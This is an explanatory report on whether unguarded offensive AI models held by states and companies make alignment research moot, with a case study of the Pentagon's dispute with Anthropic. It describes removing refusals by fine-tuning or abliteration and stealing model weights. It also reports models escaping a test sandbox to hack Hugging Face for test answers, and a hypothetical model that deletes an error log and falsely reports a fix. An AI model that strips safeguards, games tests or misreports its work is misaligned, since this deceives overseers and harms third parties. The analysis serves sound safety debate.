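# Do Unguarded Offensive AI Models Built by Well-Resourced Actors Make Alignment Research Moot?

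## What are guardrails, and how does a model come to lack them?

Guardrails, or safeguards, are measures that stop an artificial intelligence (AI) model from helping people with harmful requests. Some are part of the model itself, which is trained to refuse such requests. Others are outside the model and include filters on its inputs and outputs, monitoring of customers' accounts, and terms of use. A model is unguarded if its makers never added such measures, if somebody has removed them, or if the company in charge has switched them off for a particular customer.

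Governments and other well-funded groups can obtain unguarded models, and some critics conclude that research on making AI safe no longer has a point. Judging whether they are right requires some understanding of how a model acquires its abilities, its tendency to follow instructions and its refusals, because these have partly different origins and removing one does not necessarily remove the others.

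"Unguarded" also differs from "offensive". An offensive model is one that someone has trained, adapted or used for attacks, especially on computer networks. A chatbot that never refuses a request but writes poor code is unguarded, yet of little use to an intruder. A capable hacking model that follows orders only from vetted staff, and only against listed targets, is offensive but still has guardrails of a kind.

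### From raw text to a working assistant

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a network of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them slightly whenever the model gets an example wrong. After enough examples, the model produces useful output.

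The first stage of training is pretraining. Developers collect and clean an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and the network learns to predict how each passage continues. In the process it learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that over a hundred experts helped to prepare, describes runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet.

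Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to typical requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kind of answer they preferred more likely. Developers can also reward answers that a computer can check, such as a proof or a piece of code. This last practice can improve the model's abilities as well as its behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training. Most of a model's core knowledge still comes from pretraining, according to research reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

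Refusal training uses the same tools. If raters score "I can't help with that" above a recipe for a bomb, training shifts the model's weights towards declining. Developers then write trick requests that get round the refusals, train the model to decline those as well, and repeat the process when users find new tricks. All this training has considerable commercial value. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, point out that GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, could already write homework essays. Its tendency to repeat and amplify offensive stereotypes from its training data kept it from the general public, and RLHF largely fixed that.

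Refusal training mostly leaves a model's underlying knowledge intact. A model that refuses to explain a poison has usually still been trained on toxicology texts, and Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Someone who removes the refusals therefore restores the ability without having to teach the model the subject. Developers can also try to keep dangerous material out of pretraining, which is a different safeguard with its own difficulties.

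### Safeguards outside the weights

Most people use a model through a product and never handle its weights. The company that runs the product can add further barriers. A filter, often a smaller AI model, scans requests and replies and blocks those that look dangerous. Staff and software watch accounts for patterns of abuse. The company can also check who its customers are before giving them access. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found people using it in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this because it oversees the system Claude runs on.

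Any of these layers can fail, so companies use several together. Users still find jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a guarded model into answering, for instance by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. A jailbroken model still has guardrails that failed on one occasion, so this report does not count it as unguarded. The company may notice the jailbreak, close the account and train the next version to resist it. An unguarded model can be misused without a jailbreak, and often nobody is monitoring its use.

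### Obedience and refusal

People use "alignment" to mean two different things. One is intent alignment, which means that a model does what its operator wants, whether or not the operator's aims are good. The other is the goal of refusal training, a model that declines harmful requests no matter who makes them. Alignment research, in the broad sense of work on making AI systems reliably pursue what they are meant to pursue, includes both.

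Writers in the field do not always say whether they are discussing a model's obedience or its refusal to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. That definition covers both a model that destroys its user's files and one that helps its user destroy someone else's. OpenAI (2025) uses a narrower definition in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. There, "misaligned goals" means pursuing the wrong objective, as when a user asks an assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists preventing serious harm as a company goal, and separately describes a chain of command in which models follow instructions from OpenAI,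 from the businesses that build on its models and from users. Narayanan and colleagues use "model alignment" for technical methods that modify a model to prevent harm, and when they discuss adversaries they mostly mean refusals. A reader who moves between these texts can easily mistake a finding about refusals for a finding about obedience.

A model can have intent alignment but no refusal training. In a hypothetical case, an officer in a military cyber unit tells such a model to break into a named server in an adversary's supply network, copy the shipping schedules and touch nothing else. The model gets in, copies the schedules and stops. It has done exactly what the officer wanted, which was to steal from the server's owners.

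If the officer instead uses a model with refusal training but poor intent alignment, it declines the break-in. The officer then asks why the unit's own backups keep failing, which no policy forbids. The model deletes the error log and reports that the problem is solved, because its training rewarded a clean log as much as a repair. A model with neither property would carry out the break-in and then continue into a nearby hospital's network, because its training rewarded it for bringing back more data. Only a model with both properties would refuse the break-in and fix the backups.

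Refusal can be a form of obedience. When a commercial model refuses the officer's request, it is following the instructions of the company that trained it, which take priority over the officer's. If the military unit trains the model itself, developer and operator are the same party, and a refusal no longer serves that party unless the unit wants limits on its own staff, as it may well do.

### Misuse and loss of control

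The two kinds of alignment correspond roughly to two kinds of danger. Misuse is harm that a person intends and an AI model helps cause. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people who run it. The theft of the shipping schedules is misuse, even if the officer's own government considers it lawful. The excursion into the hospital is loss of control. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks similarly, into "malicious use" and "malfunctions", but they reserve the phrase "loss of control scenario" for the extreme case in which AI systems escape anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The sense used here also includes smaller accidents from which the operators recover.

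An accident in July 2026 helps to show where misuse ends and loss of control begins. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its own models "with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". The models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI had reduced the refusals on purpose but had not ordered an attack on Hugging Face, so this was loss of control and not misuse.

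Full refusals might still have prevented the break-in, if the models had declined to attack a real company. Refusal training can act as a backstop when intent alignment fails, so anyone who removes it for another reason also loses that backstop.

Some harms belong to both categories. Narayanan and colleagues describe an attacker who emails someone whose AI assistant reads their mail. Instructions in the email trick the assistant into handing over private data. This is misuse because the attacker intends the harm, but the assistant also acts against the wishes of the person it works for.

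### Four routes to an unguarded model

An actor who trains a model from scratch has no guardrails to remove. The base model has had no refusal training, and its makers can teach it to follow instructions without also teaching it to decline any. The obstacle is cost, which Bengio and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of dollars for developing a leading system from scratch. The developer must also be able to turn that money into chips, data and know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research institute RAND, describes the know-how as spread across source code, documents, conversations, experimental systems and human expertise, so no one can buy or steal it as a single file, though a brief conversation can reveal parts of it. The large AI companies have the money and these resources, and so do the richest states if they can hire or direct such a company.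 Narayanan and colleagues regard a well-funded government as "perfectly capable" of training its own model at a cost that is "dropping exponentially". The two views of cost are compatible because a given level of ability gets cheaper every year while the most capable model of the day stays expensive.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can lower the cost further. Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which the fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting the cost of pretraining the model that was fine-tuned.

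Modifying an open-weight model is far cheaper. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and change. Most such models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, are not fully open source, because the developer withholds the training code and data. Customers of a closed model send requests to the company's computers and never hold the weights. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity quoted by CBS News, compares a model to a helper, saying that some companies control your dealings with it and others let you take it home.

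A user who runs a model on their own hardware can leave out external safeguards such as filters, and no company sees the requests. Removing the refusals trained into the weights takes a little more work. Further training on suitable examples undoes them, and so does "abliteration", a way of stripping out a model's safety constraints. The actor needs a download, hardware that can run the model, and either some skill in fine-tuning or, as Narayanan and colleagues remark, a small budget to pay someone who has it. Criminals and hobbyists can do this as well as states can. They are limited to the abilities of the models that developers choose to publish, and Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

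Developers also cannot take back a model's weights once they have published them. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update to the closed model GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month.

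A third kind of actor leaves the weights with the company and asks it to lift the restrictions. The company can turn off a filter for one customer, or supply a version of the model that refuses less. This requires a contract and the company's trust, and the likely recipients are government agencies, vetted security firms and the developer's own test teams. Companies already select customers in this way. Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat* that in April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a cybersecurity-focused model, to only a small group of organisations so that they could defend themselves, and that OpenAI and Google made similar limited releases. Restricting who can use a model does not by itself lift its safeguards, but it gives the company a way to lift them for selected customers.

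Privileged access can remove some safeguards and leave others in place. A company may give a customer a model that no longer refuses to write attack code, but still log each request and keep the ability to end the arrangement. An agency that doesn't want to be monitored therefore has a reason to prefer a model of its own.

Theft is the remaining route. A closed model's weights are data on a company's computers, and an intruder or a disloyal employee may be able to copy them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) examines who could do this and how. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote it, the study identifies 38 distinct attack methods and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. The study also proposes five levels of protection. A later paper, *SL5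 Standard for AI Security*, develops requirements for the highest level, which is meant to plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand attackers this capable.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the developer's filters and account monitoring. But refusal training is part of the weights, so the thief has to remove it, just as the user of an open-weight model does. They also need enough chips to run what may be a very large model. The thief gets a frontier model without paying to develop it, but to keep up with the developer's next version, they must break in again or learn to train a successor.

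## What exactly is the argument that alignment research is moot?

A government that wants an unguarded model can train one, modify an open-weight model, persuade a company to lift its restrictions, or steal the weights. If any of these works, teaching ChatGPT or Claude to refuse dangerous requests does not affect the model the government gets. On this basis, some critics also doubt the wider effort to align AI systems. Their arguments differ, and most do not call the whole field pointless; the word "moot" comes from a footnote.

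### Model alignment against a well-funded adversary

The footnote is from the late 2023 essay by Narayanan and two colleagues, which Lazar (2023) announced on 2 December in *AI Snake Oil post on Model Alignment*. Researchers had kept finding ways to get past chatbots' refusals, and some commentators concluded that alignment was falling behind AI's capabilities and that drastic steps, such as pausing AI, were warranted. Narayanan and colleagues thought the alarm was misplaced because people were blaming alignment for failing to do something it could never have done.

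They use "model alignment" to mean technical methods that modify the model itself. The main one is training on human feedback (RLHF), but they extend the argument to supervised fine-tuning and prompt crafting (steering a model with carefully written instructions). They exclude filters that use a second model to screen requests and replies. They concede that changes to pretraining might hold up better, perhaps with some drawbacks for legitimate users.

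They make three claims, each about a different group of people. The first is that model alignment has largely solved the problem of chatbots producing toxic text for ordinary users who mean no harm. A couple of weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released its Galactica model and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. Users can still get toxic text out of ChatGPT, but only by deliberately trying.

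Their second claim is that model alignment does nothing to stop an adversary with some programming skill or a little money. The leading example is a well-funded body, perhaps a government, that wants to find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. It doesn't need ChatGPT because it can train its own model. A scammer or a terrorist group can't do that, but can pay someone to fine-tune the refusals out of an open model. The authors argue that even a worldwide ban on new open models would come too late to stop scams and disinformation, because the models already in circulation are good enough for both.

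That leaves casual adversaries, such as a teenager who generates dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. The authors rate model alignment as useful against them, as one line of defence among many. Casual adversaries use finished products and rarely tinker with open models, so a company can add other defences, such as scanning for the odd strings of characters that jailbreak a model.

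The authors therefore conclude that society must prepare for a world in which unaligned models exist, and must defend the "attack surfaces" that attackers would aim them at. Their examples are social media, a target of disinformation, and software code, a target of AI-assisted bug hunting. On catastrophic risks, they advise readers not to rely on model alignment "until and unless there are fundamental breakthroughs". *AI safety is not a model property*, a companion essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that aligning models is not useless. Refusals matter, for example, when a user asks for sexual material involving children, because that output is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

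The footnote deals with AI that goes rogue, seeks power or deceives people. It argues that there is no reason to think a rogue AI will at some point be more capable than people who use AI to do harm, so society will have to prepare for well-resourced malicious users well before it has to prepare for a rogue AI. It concludes that, because model alignment gives no protection against those users, the question of whether it would protect anyone from a rogue AI "is moot".

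The last step does not follow as stated, because expecting one danger first does not remove the need to prepare for a different one later. The reasoning works if the defences that society builds against malicious users would also stop a rogue AI of similar ability, because those defences would be in place before the rogue AI appeared. Narayanan and colleagues may well have something like this in mind, since they strongly emphasise attack surfaces, but they do not say so explicitly. They also use "moot" to describe a question about rogue AI, not a field of research. Elsewhere in the essay, they expect alignment to become more important as AI systems gain autonomy.

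### The power that AI confers

In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) assumes that somebody has already built artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. In his scenario, a doomsday cultist asks the ASI to design a deadly airborne virus and help release it. Nielsen models the cultist on members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group that made and used sarin gas in the 1990s.

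Nielsen doubts that training the system to refuse would work for long, partly because some organisations won't want the refusals. He thinks national militaries are unlikely to accept a model that withholds dangerous truths, and that many open-source groups will feel the same. Removing refusals also looks cheap. He cites an experiment led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose group spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open model and made it far more helpful to someone trying to produce pandemic agents.

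Nielsen also sees a deeper asymmetry between building a model that understands reality and deciding what it should refuse to reveal. The first has a clear and stable target, but the second depends on social agreement, which shifts over time and differs between groups. Anyone who wants an unrestricted system can skip the second task, so Nielsen calls alignment "intrinsically an unstable situation".

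Nielsen thinks the danger is the power that AI confers, whether people wield it or an AI that has escaped their control does. He says that he neither dismisses rogue AI nor worries only about misuse. He treats a rogue ASI as one instance of a more general problem that he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and some grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A bomb actually takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce,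 but nobody knew that until physicists had done the work.

The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines that condition by three features:

- States have only a limited capacity to stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
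- The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, above all where national security is at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means an event at least as bad as either the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

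Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into types, and two of them matter for unguarded AI. In a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction becomes so easy that the few people with apocalyptic motives, such as Nielsen's cultist, are enough to bring it about. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to do it. Bostrom illustrates this with an alternative Cold War in which neither superpower could hide its missile submarines, so whoever struck first would survive more or less unharmed and each side would be afraid to wait. A state whose offensive AI model works only if the state attacks first would be in a similar position. Type-2a is usually the closer fit when critics of alignment research talk about well-resourced actors.

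Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not think civilisation would be doomed if it were true. He lists four possible ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, narrowing the range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He sees only limited promise in the first two.

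The 2019 paper is about technology in general, and Nielsen turned it into a criticism of alignment research. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) is blunter about unguarded models than he was a year earlier. He writes that whatever safety measures are possible in principle, "many organizations will build less- or un-guardrailed versions ...". He names DARPA, the American military's research agency, and expects many companies to have good reasons to build such models as well. For instance, a firm that develops gene therapies needs viruses that infect human cells and evade the immune system, the same traits that make a pandemic virus dangerous.

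Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI to trying to make matches "safe". Nobody puts guardrails on matches, but as of 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including measures such as better materials, compliance with fire codes, and detection. He calls work on the AI system itself "technical alignment" and work on the world around it "external alignment". He thinks society badly neglects external alignment because the market seldom pays for it.

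He considers technical alignment a subsidiary goal, not a pointless one, and compares it to arm strength for a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. Weak arms are worth fixing, but a swimmer who trains nothing else will eventually get slower. His harsher charge is that methods such as RLHF speed up the arrival of dangerous capabilities by making AI products acceptable to customers, governments and the media.

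In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini discusses Inchul Yum's related argument that progress on alignment probably reduces safety overall because it makes AI systems easier for malicious actors to control. Kirk-Giannini is sceptical. Whether or not Yum is right, his argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment research is moot, since research that helps malicious actors control their systems does affect those systems.

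### Obedient systems under rival owners

Yum's worry about controllable systems resembles a scenario in Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, in which alignment research succeeds and disaster follows anyway. Herd's scenario concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can.

Herd expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders rather than pursue the good of humanity. He argues that people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of everyone else's. A system that follows instructions also looks easier to build than one with good values of its own. If progress is fairly gradual, the first owner must decide whether to attempt a "pivotal act", an action that prevents anyone else from building AGI. This would probably mean sabotaging rival projects through their software and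 then monitoring the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war, and the owner may not have the nerve to try.

If nobody intervenes, more and more groups acquire AGIs, which soon become able to improve themselves. Sooner or later an owner tells an AGI to hide, build its own factories, make itself more intelligent and develop new weapons until one works. Herd thinks that whoever does this first probably wins. He likens the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. Because there is no next round, fear of retaliation doesn't hold anyone back. Each new owner also raises the chance that at least one is ruthless enough to start.

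No AI in this scenario disobeys anyone. The scenario assumes that researchers have achieved intent alignment, so it gives no reason to think that such alignment is impossible or irrelevant. Herd denies only that obedience is enough to keep people safe. He believed this kind of alignment was solvable, but he was no longer sure he wanted to keep helping solve it until he understood the consequences better.

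In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd says both that a pivotal act would be difficult and that the first attacker would probably win. One commenter pointed out a tension between these claims. An attack that defeats every rival and stops new ones from appearing is itself a pivotal act, so if the first attacker can do that, a pivotal act is not so difficult. If a pivotal act is too hard, the first attacker cannot stay dominant either, because someone else will build another AGI and displace it.

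The answer in the thread was that a pivotal act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so decent owners would put it off, and the person who finally went ahead might be the worst of them. This is sensible, but it replaces the original worry, that nobody could stop AGI from spreading, with the worry that the wrong person might be the one to stop it. Herd moved the same way after the discussion, adding that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, however risky it was.

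Other commenters questioned how strongly the world favours attackers. One thought biotechnology came closest to Herd's description and doubted that other fields resembled it. Another observed that every owner would have superhuman advice, and that a well-designed AI would warn its owner if an order was likely to end in disaster. On guardrails, a third pointed out that anyone can turn an open model with good values into one that merely obeys, with little loss of ability.

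Herd himself thought that a handful of governments with such systems might coexist for a while, much as nine nuclear powers have so far. He mainly hoped that the first people to control AGI would see the danger and declare a global moratorium. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, he later suggested that the American government, perhaps together with China, might slow the spread of AGI. He thought this would help people survive "if we can solve intent alignment", so alignment research is still necessary in his view.

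### The argument in numbered premises

None of these writers defends the flat claim that alignment research is moot. It takes pieces from several of them to build it:

1. Well-resourced actors will have powerful unguarded models.
2. Guardrails on other people's models do not affect those unguarded models.
3. The harm that such actors can do with them is catastrophic, and it comes before any catastrophe caused by AI that escapes its operators' control.
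4. Nobody can prevent or restrict these models, or outpace them with better defences.
5. Therefore, alignment research does not lower the total risk from AI.

Narayanan and colleagues argue that governments can train their own models and that refusals elsewhere will not stop them. They also expect malicious users to become a threat before rogue AI does. They still think something can be done, and they wrote their essay to direct effort towards defending attack surfaces. Nielsen provides the catastrophic scale and much of the pessimism about keeping models guarded, but he too wants society to build defences. Herd gives a reason to fear that defence will fail once many rival owners have powerful systems, but hopes that the earliest owners will keep the number of owners small. Someone who asserts all four premises is therefore more pessimistic about action outside the model than any of these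 writers.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

The conclusion is also broader than premise 2 supports. Premise 2 is about guardrails, especially refusals. It is hard to dispute when a state trains its own model, because a refusal trained into Claude has no effect on a different model in a military data centre. But the conclusion covers all alignment research, including work on intent alignment.

The problem becomes clear if we use the same narrow term throughout the argument. If the term is "refusal training", the conclusion is that refusal training on commercial models does not lower the risk from actors who have unguarded ones. This modest conclusion follows fairly easily. If the term is "intent alignment", premise 2 becomes the claim that research on making models do what their operators want has no effect on unguarded models. The fact that people can strip out refusals cheaply does not support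 that claim. Unlike a refusal, which belongs to a particular model, a method for making models follow instructions more reliably is knowledge that anyone who learns it can apply to their own model.

In the earlier example, one of the military cyber unit's hypothetical models copied the shipping schedules it was sent to get and stopped, while another continued into a hospital's network. Neither model had any refusal training, but their difference in intent alignment determined whether a hospital was attacked.

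The same shift occurs in the footnote. Narayanan and colleagues define model alignment broadly enough to cover both meanings, so they are not misusing their own term. But they think it won't stop malicious users because such people can fine-tune refusals away or never train them in. This evidence about refusals does little to show whether alignment would stop a rogue AI, which is a question about obedience. Nielsen's "technical alignment" is equally broad. It includes making systems do what the user intends and stopping them from doing things that society considers unsafe, even at a user's request. The cheap fine-tuning he describes undoes the second but leaves the first largely intact. Herd separates the two meanings, so he can describe a world where alignment has succeeded and everyone is still in danger.

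Others object to the word "alignment" itself. *The problem with the word alignment* (Grietzer, 2024) argues that the concept creates bias and confusion. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) proposes asking whether an AI system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost" instead of whether it is aligned in the abstract. "For whom" is useful here because a model that faithfully follows a military unit's orders is aligned for the unit but not for the people it attacks.

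The argument needs one more premise to reach its conclusion, either that research on intent alignment makes no difference to how unguarded models behave, or that any difference it makes does not change the total risk, including the risk from AI that acts against its operators. Neither claim follows from the four premises above.

### What would count as evidence

Premise 1, that well-resourced actors will have powerful unguarded models, has so far rested on predictions. Narayanan and colleagues inferred it from what governments can afford, and Nielsen from what militaries are likely to want. Contracts, official descriptions of military systems, or a company's admission that it had switched off refusals for an agency would be better evidence. Whether the models are powerful needs to be checked separately. The premise would be much weaker if governments turned out to depend on guarded commercial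 products, or if their own unguarded models were years behind the best.

The evidence for premise 2 depends on how an actor got the model. A state that trained its own has no guardrails to defeat, so there is nothing to test. For a downloaded or stolen model, the evidence is how much skill, time and money it takes to remove the refusals or restore knowledge that the developer left out. Nielsen discusses Evo 2, a biological model whose developers trained it on sequence data from about 128,000 genomes but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. The model then did extremely badly when prompted to generate viruses that infect humans. Its developers warned that further training might get round this measure, and Nielsen thinks it almost certainly would. Failure by an expert team with a realistic budget would be evidence against the premise, while a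 quick and cheap success would be evidence for it.

Premise 3 combines a claim about scale with a claim about timing. On scale, a cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a week would be terrible but would still fall far short of Bostrom's definition of devastation. Useful evidence would include records of real attacks and trials comparing what people achieve with and without an unguarded model. On timing, researchers can date and compare incidents of misuse and loss of control. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would count as loss of control, though the damage was far from catastrophic. If both kinds of harm are growing together, it is hard to argue that one must come before the other.

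Premise 4 is the most ambitious because it requires prevention, restriction and defence all to fail, so a critic can attack it at any of those points. For example, controls on chip exports might measurably slow a rival's progress, developers might keep their weights from capable intruders, or defenders with AI might fix software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Partial success would also count, since a year's delay gives defenders another year to prepare. Nielsen now prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is rather than whether it is vulnerable, and this premise is also better treated as a matter of degree. Herd and Nielsen are mainly worried about systems more capable than today's, so success against present models would be encouraging but would not settle whether the same measures would work against more capable ones.

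The conclusion that alignment research is moot needs different evidence, about whether unguarded models follow their operators' orders. If these models reliably do so without any help from alignment research, the conclusion becomes easier to defend. If they go beyond their assigned targets, and alignment methods make this happen less often, the research reduces a risk that guardrails on other models cannot.

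## Are states and companies building or using offensive models without guardrails?

By late 2026 at least one state had frontier models with far fewer guardrails than ordinary customers get. The best evidence comes from a court case between the American military and one of its suppliers, because both sides had to tell a judge which safeguards the military's version had. The evidence about intelligence agencies is weaker and comes mostly from unnamed officials talking to newspapers. The public evidence about China is mainly allegations by American politicians and companies.

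### What the Pentagon already had

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these models in its section of undisputed facts.

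Commercial Claude combines safety training with monitoring and a usage policy. Claude Gov has much less monitoring and a much looser usage policy. Its monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. By January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only as contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the military did with the model.

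So a state had a leading company's permission to use its model for hacking, with no outside monitoring, before any public dispute began. The only technical barrier left was whatever refusals Anthropic had trained into Claude Gov, and even those appear to have been negotiable. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

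This is strong evidence that companies lift safeguards for governments, but weaker evidence of attacks, since permission to conduct offensive operations does not show that anyone conducted them with Claude Gov.

### The demand for any lawful use

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause that let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Senior officials put the original list at 25 pages, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

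Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued over those two uses by email between December and early March. Anthropic's reasons were partly political, since it believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that legislators had not foreseen. Its other reasons concerned reliability. Anthropic thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably, and that a surveillance system built on it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Both reliability concerns are about intent alignment, and they would apply equally to a model that never refused anything.

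Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memorandum on 9 January 2026 that required an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract to buy AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to the Inquirer article, he said that Raytheon doesn't tell the military how to use the missiles it makes. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its contractors, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

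Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day, and formal determinations followed in early March. Governments normally reserve this designation for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon then went to other suppliers, and by May it had signed major agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. In September Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said soldiers were using newer versions of ChatGPT, as well as Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, on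 Maven, a system that analyses intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes.

Since Hegseth's memorandum covers every AI contract, these vendors presumably accepted the clause that Anthropic rejected. Their models aren't necessarily unguarded as a result, because a lawful-use clause removes the vendor's contractual limits but doesn't change the model's weights. A model could still refuse an order that the contract permits. Vincent describes the models on GenAI.mil as tuned for government but doesn't say whether the tuning reduced refusals.

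The third route to an unguarded model is for a company to lift the restrictions. The episode shows that the company's consent matters less than it first appears, because a government can switch to a more willing supplier. In this case, the government also threatened to compel the unwilling supplier.

### The courts and the meaning of a restriction

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic lacked access to Claude once the military deployed it. Lin also noted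 that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April, three judges let the designation stand while they considered the case, according to the order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). On 25 September they upheld it by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can be in force at once. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, while the law in the D.C. case covers manipulation by "any person", which is broad enough to include a domestic supplier with no hostile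 intent.

The judges in the majority thought Claude's training could itself be the problem. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On this view, a refusal trained into the model resembles a defect the supplier built in on purpose. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

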